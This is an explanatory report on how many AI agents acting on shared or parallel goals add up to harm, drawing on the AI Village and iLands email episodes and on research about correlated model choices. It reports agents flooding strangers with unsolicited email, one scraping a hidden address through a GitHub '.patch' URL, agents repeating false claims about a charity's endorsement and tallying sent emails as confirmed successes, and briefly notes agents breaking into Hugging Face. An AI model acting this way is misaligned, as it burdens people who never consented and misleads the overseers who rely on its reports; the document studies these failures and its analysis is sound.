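# How acceptable actions by many AI agents with a shared goal add up to harm

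## What is an aggregate side effect?

Suppose ten AI agents are raising money for the same children's hospital. Each finds the same retired engineer, who gave to a similar cause last year, and sends one short email. Every email is polite, accurate and relevant, and the engineer would have been glad to get any one of them. But all ten arrive in a single morning. The engineer opens them all to see whether they differ, answers none, and overlooks a neighbour's note that arrived among them.

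An aggregate side effect is harm to someone or something outside the goal that comes from the sum of many actions, each acceptable on its own. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The framework uses the term "principal" for the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. A side effect is any consequence outside the goal the principal set. The recipient is the person, project or system on the receiving end of the actions, and its capacity is how much it can handle in a given time before quality falls or useful items go missing. The neighbour's note went missing because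 the morning's mail had exceeded the engineer's capacity.

People could always have done this to one another, and sometimes did, but writing ten good letters used to take ten people an afternoon. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that many social processes work only because the number of humans, and how much each can do, is physically limited. Agents loosen those limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that interactions between agents will come to outnumber those that involve a human, so agents may soon burden one another as well as people.

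### The arithmetic of ten emails

As a hypothetical example, suppose the first message saves its reader 5 minutes, perhaps by sparing them a search. Repeats save no time, and each message takes 1 minute to read. If n messages arrive, where n is at least one, the reader's net gain is 5 − n minutes. With one sender, the reader gains 4 minutes; with five, nothing; and with ten, the reader loses 5 minutes.

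Suppose each sender counts only its own message. The message is worth 5 minutes to the engineer and takes up 1, so the sender expects a net gain of 4 minutes and sends it. All ten senders do the same. Their forecasts add up to a gain of 40 minutes, but the engineer ends up 5 minutes worse off.

The forecasts correctly include all ten minutes of reading time, so the 45-minute gap comes entirely from the benefit. Each sender claimed the same 5 minutes, but only one could deliver them, and the other nine claims add up to 45 minutes. Courtesy is therefore a weak safeguard here. A sender that cares about the reader's time and weighs it honestly still arrives at +4, because it lacks information about the other senders.

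Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning an effect of a decision on someone who had no part in making it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents that act in the world. When an agent places an order, the order changes a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash, but neither was a party to the delegation that authorised it. Similarly, the engineer agreed to none of the ten delegations. The usual remedies are liability, which makes the actor pay afterwards, and regulation, which constrains the action beforehand. But liability requires someone to trace the harm to an actor, which is harder with the emails than with smoking chimneys. Each chimney does some damage whatever the others do, whereas an email to the engineer does 4 minutes of good if it comes first and 1 minute of harm if it comes later, and you can't tell which from its text.

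In real cases, a second email may contain something new, and a tenth may do far more harm than wasting a minute if it leads the reader to stop opening mail from strangers. Either effect moves the break-even point, but the general pattern holds as long as the benefit levels off while the harm keeps rising.

### Volume, redundancy and correlation

Three things can produce the harm, and they can occur apart or together.

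Volume is the total number of actions that land on one target in a given time. It can cause harm even when no action repeats another. If each of the ten emails instead brought different news worth 5 minutes to the engineer, reading them all would take 10 minutes and gain 50. But if the engineer has only six minutes for email, four useful messages go unread, and they may be the most useful ones.

German social courts are a larger example. They largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which studies how public services are strained by surges in requests that AI agents make easier to submit. A claimant with their own case isn't duplicating anyone else's, and making public services easier to reach is good in itself. The strain arises because many services already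 run close to capacity. Longer filings add to it even when the number of filings stays the same, because they take clerks more time to process.

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases of such surges from 11 jurisdictions, including a case only if an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change in demand to AI. They say this design supports no causal or quantitative claim about AI's effect. In almost all the cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand, so the dataset is better evidence of how easier writing affects systems with fixed capacity than of what autonomous agents do.

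An action is redundant when it repeats what another agent has already done and uses time or resources for little or no benefit. Suppose two agents working for one firm each telephone the same garage to ask when it closes. The second call wastes a minute of somebody's time, even though the garage is nowhere near its capacity. Not every repeat is redundant. Hammond and colleagues note that a principal may deploy several agents on one task so that if one fails, another can still succeed. A second attempt is useful while the first might still fail, but becomes redundant once the first has succeeded.

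Correlation is the tendency of agents built on the same model, or given the same information, to make the same choice. Unlike volume and redundancy, which are loads on the recipient, it is a tendency of the agents. It does harm mainly by concentrating on one recipient a total that would be manageable if spread out. Suppose the original numbers apply, but the ten agents, sending one email each, can choose among ten equally suitable donors. If each agent picks a different donor, the donors gain 40 minutes in total. If each agent picks at random, about 6.5 donors on average get at least one email, and the total gain falls to about 23 minutes. If all ten agents pick the same donor, the total is a loss of 5 minutes, and nine donors who would have welcomed an email get none.

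In a small example, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails from agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). He guessed that the models' training data marks him as someone to write to about such concerns. Two emails burden nobody, but if he is right, the same training would lead a thousand agents to write to him as readily as two. A shared signal can have the same effect without shared training. Fast Company reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted on social media about an email from an agent and soon heard from more agents that had seen the post.

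### Joint goals and parallel goals

The ten agents in the hospital story could have either a joint goal or parallel goals, depending on who launched them. If the hospital's fundraising office launched them as a team, they have a joint goal, meaning one goal given to a group. The AI Village is a real example. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village's agents as having a shared goal, a group chat and email. If ten supporters of the hospital each asked a personal assistant to raise money for it, the agents have parallel goals, meaning the same kind of goal given separately to agents that may not know about one another.

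The wording of the agents' instructions does not settle whether their objectives are individual or collective. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of traders in a financial market who all have the same goal of maximising their own profit. Their objectives are still individual, because each can pursue its own even at the others' expense. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write one program together have different jobs but a single collective goal. Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction between symmetric and identical goals. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, while two team-mates who win or lose together have identical ones.

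The difference largely determines who could coordinate the agents. The fundraising office can tell its ten agents to keep a shared list of people they have contacted, but the ten supporters cannot easily do this because they may never learn of one another. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much shared governance the agents have. One organisation may run all the agents and have authority over the whole system. Several organisations may deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, where a platform or contract can bind them. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody has authority over all of them.

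The kind of goal agents have does not always determine whether a single party runs them. A company that sells fundraising assistants to ten thousand customers has given its agents parallel goals, but it runs all of them and could in principle count how many are writing to the engineer. When the ten assistants come from ten companies, the engineer may be the only party who sees all ten emails.

### What makes an action individually reasonable

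In this definition, an action is acceptable on its own, or individually reasonable, if a reviewer who saw only that agent's log (the record of what it read and did) would accept it. For example, the reviewer of the fourth hospital email would see a search, a suitable donor and a courteous message. The maker of DB Pro, a database tool, received a sales email from an agent on the iLands platform and wrote that he could not fault its targeting.

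The test excludes some cases that look similar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that misreads one page and places forty bad orders before anyone looks. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. In both cases, many actions add up to harm, but a single log records all of them, so a reviewer could object based on that log alone. The result also depends on what the log happens to contain. If the fourth agent had opened a shared folder and seen three earlier emails to the same engineer, a reviewer could have objected to its email based on its own log.

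When the test is met, a search for the step that went wrong will fail. Reid and colleagues name three ways in which investigators can lose track of which agent caused an outcome. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but the decisive step hard to pick out. Better record-keeping helps with both. In the third, which they call diffuse causation, there is no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, and it can be attributed only to the participating agents as a set. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the components does not always produce a good effect for the whole, so the effect has to be assessed at the level of the whole. Someone may still be to blame for not looking beyond a log that shows no faulty step.

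### Neighbouring problems

An aggregate side effect most closely resembles the tragedy of the commons. When herders share a pasture, each keeps the whole gain from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each adds cows until the pasture fails. Language models can also overuse shared resources. In GovSim, a set of simulations of fishing, grazing and pollution that Hammond and colleagues describe, even the most advanced of 15 models sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases.

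The herders, however, have rival interests, while the hospital's agents may agree completely. One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether the harm would stop if everyone learned what everyone else was doing. The herders may already know, and each still gains by adding a cow. The hospital's agents would stop after the first email, since none of them gains anything by writing second. Ten agents working for ten different charities fall somewhere between. They would compete for the engineer's attention as the herders compete for grass, so information alone may not be enough to stop the extra emails.

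Collusion is close to the opposite failure. Hammond and colleagues use the word for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, as when pricing algorithms at competing German petrol stations learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. Those algorithms coordinate too well, so a regulator would want to weaken the link between them, whereas the hospital's agents coordinate too little. Anyone designing remedies faces a trade-off, because a channel that lets agents avoid writing to the same person could also let them fix a price.

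In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson classes this case as unsanctioned coordination in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It is not an aggregate side effect, because the individual acts were themselves unacceptable.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the broadest classification of such failures, but aggregate side effects fit into it only partly. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together, such as when ten emails annoy the engineer into not donating. Conflict is a deliberately broad category. It covers agents with different but overlapping objectives that end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none, such as when ten charities wear out the same donor. The third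 category is collusion.

But suppose the engineer gives anyway. The agents have achieved their objective, so under a scheme based on objectives, nothing has failed, even though the engineer has still lost the time and the neighbour's note. A later passage in the same report, on correlated and compounding failures, fits this case better. It warns that minor harms may be tolerable in isolation but still compound in the aggregate, in a way that inspecting a single agent would not reveal.

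The classification affects how hopeful one should be. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable. That optimism seems fair for a team with a joint goal. It applies less well to parallel goals, because an agent may be good at communicating but not know that there are other agents to communicate with.

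## What happened when groups of AI agents began contacting strangers?

The example of the hospital's ten agents is hypothetical, but two similar episodes have happened. In late 2025, a small team of agents with a shared goal sent unsolicited messages to charities, journalists and programmers. In September 2026, agents on a platform with about 27,000 agents did the same to academics, reporters and software makers, but each was looking for paid work for itself.

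### The autumn emails

AI Village is an experiment that the nonprofit Sage began in April 2025. Each AI agent in it has its own computer and email account, and all the agents share a group chat. Sage regularly gives them a new goal, and on 20 October 2025 it asked them to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a website that told people which benefits they might qualify for, then looked for users.

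According to the project's own account, AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents first planned to advertise on Reddit, but a network block stopped them. On 28 October, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the others to email NGOs instead, and they divided the list by priority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted emails to GiveDirectly and three other top-priority organisations, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared messages for a second tier that included Oxfam and BRAC. By the end of the day, they had contacted more than 50 organisations. The next day, they received some automatic replies and a polite refusal from Heifer International, and some of their messages bounced. The agents sent reminders marked "TODAY ONLY" and wrote to at least 20 more organisations. By 30 October, they had sent at least 60 to 70 emails, and they later contacted every remaining organisation on their tracking sheet.

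The agents also wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts as part of a separate goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, counts about 300 attempted emails across the two campaigns in two weeks, all from four Claude models. Among the other models in the Village, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and o3 sent none. The Claude agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anybody. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quotes an earlier version of Tekofsky's post in which the agents "sent" all 300, but the few dozen that arrived are a better measure of the burden on recipients.

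Most of the emails also contained factual errors, so the episode is a poor example of an aggregate side effect. According to Tekofsky, Heifer sent two refusals from different representatives, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the group chat that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and the other Claude agents repeated and exaggerated the claim. Opus 4.1 ended up writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though its notes contained the refusal it had received, so a reviewer who saw only that agent's log would have rejected the email.

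One small visible effect of the number of emails was that two people at the same charity apparently each took the time to refuse the same tool. The agents could have used their group chat to prevent this. Instead, one agent's mistake spread through the chat to the others.

### Acts of kindness at Christmas

On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, gave the agents a holiday goal. He asked them as a group for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" within the week (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Since there were ten agents, he strongly recommended that they pursue many directions in parallel. He told them to "avoid all clustering on the same attempt" and to advise others to split up if they saw them bunching up.

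The agents divided the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would contact members of the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would contact the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On the first day, Opus sent 11 thank-you emails and Haiku sent 24. On the second day, Opus sent 12, a Claude Sonnet agent sent 14 to craft bloggers, and Haiku's count reached 31. The tally was 118 acts by the end of 24 December and 157 by the end of Christmas Day.

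The agents, however, mostly counted emails sent. Their checking procedure, "Law M", was to look for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then find the email in the Sent folder. This was rigorous, but it did not show whether the recipient was pleased. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of a note to The Carpentries, an educational nonprofit, which was considerate but gave up the confirmation that Binksmith had asked for. AI Digest mentions one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, a warm reply about a chair-caning business, so by the rule in the kickoff message the score was closer to 1 than to 157.

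These figures may be unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's narrative of the week, which carries a notice that it might contain inaccuracies. It is unclear whether the totals of 118 and 157 cover the whole team or only Haiku, and the summary at the top of the page mentions hundreds of emails. The timing of the complaints is also doubtful. In the narrative's entry for 18:10 on Christmas Day, Opus finds a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. But in the Village's logs, which Willison extracted, Opus recorded emailing him at 18:28. Either one of the times is wrong or he had already heard from another agent.

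The logs are firmer evidence, and Willison used them to reconstruct how one email came about. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus reported that it had found an email address for Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language. It had added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. Six minutes later, Opus sent Pike six paragraphs of thanks. A reviewer might well object to how Opus got the address, whatever they thought of the message.

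Pike was the third recipient of the day, after Anders Hejlsberg and van Rossum. Opus was considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson for the fourth. If AI Digest's narrative is right, Haiku had emailed both Eich and Torvalds the day before. Dividing people into categories had therefore not stopped two agents from listing the same people, because a famous programmer can be both an open-source maintainer and a figure in the AI community.

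Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he was so angry. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." Dan Abramov, a developer known for his work on the web library React, told the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

At 18:00 on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They ended the campaign and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. At 18:37, he also told them not to comment or propose code changes on GitHub. Without this second ban, the agents might have shifted the burden from email recipients to open-source maintainers, some of whom already receive large numbers of AI-written bug reports. The agents spent the rest of the day writing a guide to offering kindness only when asked, and building a form through which people could request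 help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form but got no answer that day.

### Who bore the cost

Willison, a software developer, said the Village was on the surface an interesting test of the models, but he objected that it had begun "wasting the time of people in the real world" who had no part in it. He thought Tekofsky's post about false claims missed the point, because models will obviously make mistakes and the real fault was letting them email strangers without human review. Economists would call this an externality, because Sage learned something from the emails while the recipients spent their time on them. Because the emails bore the name Claude Opus 4.5, some people were also outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

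Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not really dealt with the problem. The agents had email accounts because Sage wanted to see how well they perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event. He conceded that Sage should probably have changed their instructions earlier, when they began emailing organisations about poverty, but he thought the time wasted was "pretty minimal".

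He is probably right about the time. If 157 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost less than three hours between them, and three times as many emails would have taken about one working day. But Willison's objection does not depend on the total. The recipients had not agreed to take part, and Pike's reaction shows that the harm to a recipient can be greater than the minute lost reading the message.

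Binksmith's ban was an instruction, and the agents were still able to break it. Willison at first thought Sage should disable the email accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. It seemed that Sage would have to rely partly on instructions as long as the agents had open access to the web.

### Twenty-seven thousand agents looking for work

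iLands is a platform on which people create agents that then act largely on their own. It charges the agents for thinking and acting in "tokens", which its founder, Kaixin Tang, likens to a metabolism. About 1,000 tokens represent a dollar of computing. By Tang's figures in September 2026, a new agent started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and the average agent spent about 230 a day. Agents could earn more by publishing creations, selling services or taking on tasks. An agent whose balance reached zero entered "Deep Rest", a state from which it could recover. More than 27,000 agents lived on the platform, and 173 were in Deep Rest.

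At the average cost of about 23 cents a day, an agent's starting balance would last between 13 and 43 days. If a dollar earned outside bought a dollar of computing, one $20 job would pay for about 87 days. An agent could therefore be rejected for weeks and still make a profit from one sale.

Fewer than 1% of the agents had run out of tokens, perhaps partly because iLands was still covering much of the cost. Yet many of their emails read as though they would soon run out. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Some of the agents' owners worried too. The *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, written in the name of users and agents, asked the company to review the systems that made it hard for agents to stay active.

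The quality of the pitches varied. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo reprints one from 8 September that resembles the emails to the retired engineer. An agent called Christopher had seen Kgomo's publishing tool on the forum Hacker News. Christopher named the tool's competitors and offered a short memo on how to position it. The agent also disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". Yun also showed some restraint, reporting that it had not pitched to an outlet whose published policy ruled out AI-written submissions.

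Other pitches had little to do with the recipient. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to describe street-view images and to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes a request on 11 September from an agent called Valdris to advertise a five-page game adventure in the publication's announcements.

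Recipients' counts give a rough idea of the volume:

| Recipient | Emails from iLands agents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo, academic | About 40 | One week |
| Ernie Smith, freelance writer | More than 12 | Three days |
| Futurism, news site | More than 12 | Six weeks |
| 404 Media, news site | 3 | A few hours |

Smith's count comes from Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), which also reports a rate of half a dozen in two days. An iLands agent, favour_ilands, pointed out the discrepancy in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (2026) and concluded that the emails were real but their scale was unclear. Kgomo notes that a claim about scale would need delivery records and a defined period. People who received many emails were also more likely to write about it, so the figures in the table are weak evidence about the typical recipient.

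Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, told Koebler that he first noticed the emails on 9 September. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most then asked for a donation or payment for work. He estimated that he had received roughly 40 emails, which could have come from 40 agents that wrote once each, or about one in every 675 agents on the platform.

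### What iLands promised and what it delivered

Tang apologised to Sebo on X. He wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but he accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real. According to favour_ilands, he also wrote that the agents' autonomy was no excuse for burdening someone's inbox.

The statement about directives is plausible, since many agents can write to a well-known researcher in their field of interest without a central order. But iLands still influenced its agents by making them responsible for their own running costs and giving them the means to write to people outside the platform. In October, iLands was still promoting the successes of cold emailing on its home page. One featured agent, Pip, had written to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and won a paid commission. Another, Zack Addy, had written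 to the philosopher Toby Ord and become the first agent known to have earned US dollars. The site also mentioned a "First Paycheck program" that recognised income from outside the platform.

Tang announced four remedies, and outsiders could soon confirm one of them, an unsubscribe link that the emails carried by 15 September. Koebler confirmed that the link let recipients stop either one email or all email from iLands. The second option matters more because blocking a single agent would leave thousands of others free to write. But recipients can use the link only after they have received at least one email.

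Tang said the other three remedies were only under review. Cross-agent deduplication would stop different agents from sending the same person similar messages, rate limits would cap how fast agents send messages, and stop-contact controls would let people stop the agents from contacting them. iLands does not appear to have announced since then that it has put any of the three in place.

The platform kept growing, reporting 77,508 active agents on 23 October, almost three times Tang's figure from September. In December, the Dublin journalist Neylon (2026), in *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks*, described agents that still had to earn real money to keep running.

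### Too many emails, or any at all?

Some of the complaints would remain even if only one email had arrived. Pike received only one, and he was angry at the AI industry's spending, its effect on the planet, and being thanked by a machine. Willison holds that the decision to take up a stranger's time should remain a human one. IFLScience applies a similar rule to story ideas, accepting pitches but not from chatbots (*iLands*, 2026). Sending fewer emails would not satisfy any of them. On their view, each email was already unacceptable on its own, so the emails don't count as an aggregate side effect.

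Smith, a freelancer, objected instead that the agents were offering, for about $25, to do the kind of research he does for a living. Getting a dozen emails made this more irritating, but he would have had the same objection to one. Tangermann objected to the begging and to a profile picture that made Yun look like a child. Politer emails and a different picture would address those complaints without reducing the number of emails.

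Sebo's week is the clearest case of harm from volume. The emails concerned his own subject, and he might have found one or two of them interesting, but 40 took up time even if every one was as careful as Christopher's. Careful emails may even make the problem worse. Kgomo observes that an irrelevant pitch is easy to reject, while a specific criticism of your work takes thought to assess. In the ten-email example, better writing can increase the time it takes to read each message as well as the message's benefit.

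Some people were glad to hear from the agents. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes writing to Pip after seeing Shevlin's post. Because Bronsdon wrote first, his account does not show that people welcome unsolicited email. But he had learned of Pip only because Pip wrote to Shevlin uninvited, so a complete ban on uninvited messages would have prevented that exchange as well as the unwanted ones. Kgomo considers separately whether a message is relevant, whether it was invited, and whether the sender respects a refusal. Christopher's email was relevant but uninvited, and it included a promise to respect a refusal.

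### A team with a group chat and a crowd without one

The Village's ten agents had a shared goal, a chat where they could divide the work, and an operator who could tell them all to stop. Most of the people they wrote to in December seem to have received only one email. But dividing the work did not limit the total number of emails. Binksmith had asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, and agents that avoid one another's targets can reach more strangers.

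iLands' agents had parallel goals: each had its own balance to maintain and its own reason to write. If Tang was still reviewing cross-agent deduplication after the complaints, the agents probably had no common record of whom the others had contacted. Sebo could see the total in his inbox, and the company could in principle have counted it too, because the emails came from an iLands domain.

The group chat may not have made the difference. The Village had ten agents and iLands had 27,000, so agents on iLands could have sent one person 40 emails even if they were much less likely than the Village's agents to choose the same target. The Village's agents were also offering thanks, while most of those on iLands wanted money. Even with a chat and only nine teammates to keep track of, Opus was considering Torvalds and Eich the day after Haiku had apparently thanked them both.

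## Why do agents with the same goal crowd the same targets?

Some crowding happens by chance. When the ten fundraising agents each pick one of ten donors at random, each agent has a 9/10 chance of missing a given donor, so the chance that all ten miss that donor is (9/10)^10, or about 35%. On average, then, only about 6.5 of the ten donors get an email, and about a quarter of the ten get two or more. All ten agents would pick different donors only about once in 2,800 attempts.

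If n agents each pick one of n targets independently and at random, the expected share of targets reached is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. This falls from 65% for ten agents towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. Accidental collisions are rare when targets far outnumber agents. With 1,000 equally suitable donors, the probability that at least two of ten agents pick the same one is only about 4%.

But donors are seldom equally suitable. Suppose each agent picks the retired engineer half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. On average, the engineer now gets five emails, and only about 4.9 donors get any. If all ten agents rank the engineer first, the engineer gets all ten emails.

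*The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) models the same difficulty with N labourers who choose at the same time among N cheap restaurants for lunch. Each restaurant can feed one person, all the labourers rank the restaurants the same way, and nobody has time to try a second. If they choose at random, about 63% of them eat. If everyone who ate today goes to the top-ranked restaurant tomorrow, the figure drops to about 43%, because that restaurant can feed only one of them. It rises to about 77% if those who ate return to the same restaurant for a day before trying the best one, and those who didn't eat try restaurants that were empty. The surest solution is to assign each labourer a restaurant, which *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) calls dictatorship.

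### Why a shared goal does not break the tie

Agents that share a goal can still crowd the same target when they all have to follow the same strategy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis share a reward of 2 if they serve both groups, but only 1 if they both go to the same group. An operator who assigns one taxi to each group gets 2 every time. If the taxis must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average because they choose the same group half the time. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because while the other tosses a coin, going to either group earns the same 1.5 on average.

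The result is worse without the coin. Suppose ten copies of one agent have the same instructions, the same list of donors and no randomness. Each expects the others to write to the engineer, so all ten write to the second donor instead. Thinking further ahead does not help, since every copy takes the same extra step. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that two players who earn a reward only by choosing differently get the lowest possible payoff if both use the same deterministic algorithm with the same input.

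A group chat doesn't solve the problem if the copies all speak at once. Each announces that it will take the engineer, sees nine identical announcements, withdraws, and proposes the second donor, as do the others. To choose differently, the copies need either randomness or something that already distinguishes them, such as a name, a place in a queue or an assignment made beforehand. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces this point to a 1980 proof by Angluin about networks of anonymous processors. In the paper's method, every agent draws a random number and shares it with the others once, and the agents are ranked by their numbers. In a two-player game that rewards different choices, agents trained this way succeeded every time, while the deterministic methods stayed near 50%.

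Random numbers help less if each agent keeps its own private. The ten agents then spread over 6.5 donors on average. If everyone can see the numbers, the agent with the highest number can take the first donor, the agent with the next highest can take the second, and so on.

### How alike are the choices of AI agents?

Language models normally sample each word from a set of probabilities, so two copies with the same prompt can choose differently. To find out how often they do, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a professional athlete. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In the second, participants earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and in the third, for differing from one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer.

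| Pair | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models understood the task, and when they had to differ, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer. But copies of a model often found the same one. An agreement rate of 27% is a lot of crowding. In the example where half the agents favour the engineer, any two agents pick the same donor about 28% of the time, and half the donors hear from nobody.

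Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the models less alike. When they had a model list up to 100 valid answers, then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time, so the models could differ more than they did unprompted. Giving the models varied human personas also reduced agreement, as did raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, but people still differed more. The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, so the models are now old. Results also varied widely by model. When they should have differed, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 12% of the time, copies of GPT-4o 39%, and copies of the small model Gemma 3 93%.

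Anthropic saw similar conformity in August 2026 among agents doing longer tasks. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

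Duplicate story titles are harmless, but agents that all make the same choice can also exhaust a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that each requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Ten programs running at that rate would send that many requests in just over two hours, compared with 22 hours for one program.

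Conformity only partly explains the job queue. Asking more often may well improve an agent's chance of getting a slot, so even very different agents might have raced in the same way, much like the herders on the common pasture. A reviewer who saw 30 requests a second in one agent's log might also object to that agent's behavior on its own, because engineers usually make programs wait longer after each refusal. The donor emails are a purer case of correlation, because no agent gains by writing to someone who already has nine emails.

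Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. The table above supports that expectation, since different models agreed much less often than copies of the same model did. But when the aim was to differ, different models still agreed twice as often as people did.

A shared model is only one source of correlation. Agents may also share instructions or read the same report about the world, and even the report's format can matter. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle, told them where the others were, and let them step forward, step back or stay. GPT agents lined up in every group that received the positions as numerical summaries, but in none that received them as histograms. For Claude agents the pattern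 reversed, at the stronger of two settings for how much the agents influenced one another. A developer therefore can't predict from the choice of model alone how closely its agents will move together.

### Two roads and one warning

If agents crowd because each is unaware of the others, telling them about one another should help. The same three researchers tested this with a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources and how much a player benefits from a resource depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal (1973) proved in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* that every such game has at least one stable outcome, meaning that no player would gain by changing their choice alone.

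In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 commuters choose between two identical roads each morning. The trip on either road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on it. An even split is stable because everyone arrives in 60 minutes, and a driver who switched would take 61.6. But there are more than 100 trillion ways to split 50 drivers evenly between the two roads, and drivers have nothing in the game to help them choose the same one. They will settle into an even split if they switch one at a time, but if everyone on the slower road switches at once, the other road becomes jammed.

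The 50 commuters were agents running GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each knew its own travel times for the past five days, and the researchers varied what other information it got from a daily broadcast.

| Daily broadcast | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded, plus a warning | 95 minutes |

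With no broadcast, nearly every agent switched roads every morning. In one run, a 29:21 split became 2:48 the next day because all 29 agents on the slower road left it and only two of the other 21 switched to it. A broadcast naming the less crowded road brought the average travel time close to the 60.8 minutes expected if each agent had tossed a coin.

The one-sentence warning said that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96% of the agents then crowded onto one road and stayed there. At a 47:3 split, an agent on the busy road took 95 minutes and would have taken 26 by switching alone. Hardly any switched, even after 100 rounds. The researchers coded the agents' stated reasons in one run, and 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Each agent avoided the emptier road because it expected others to rush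 there.

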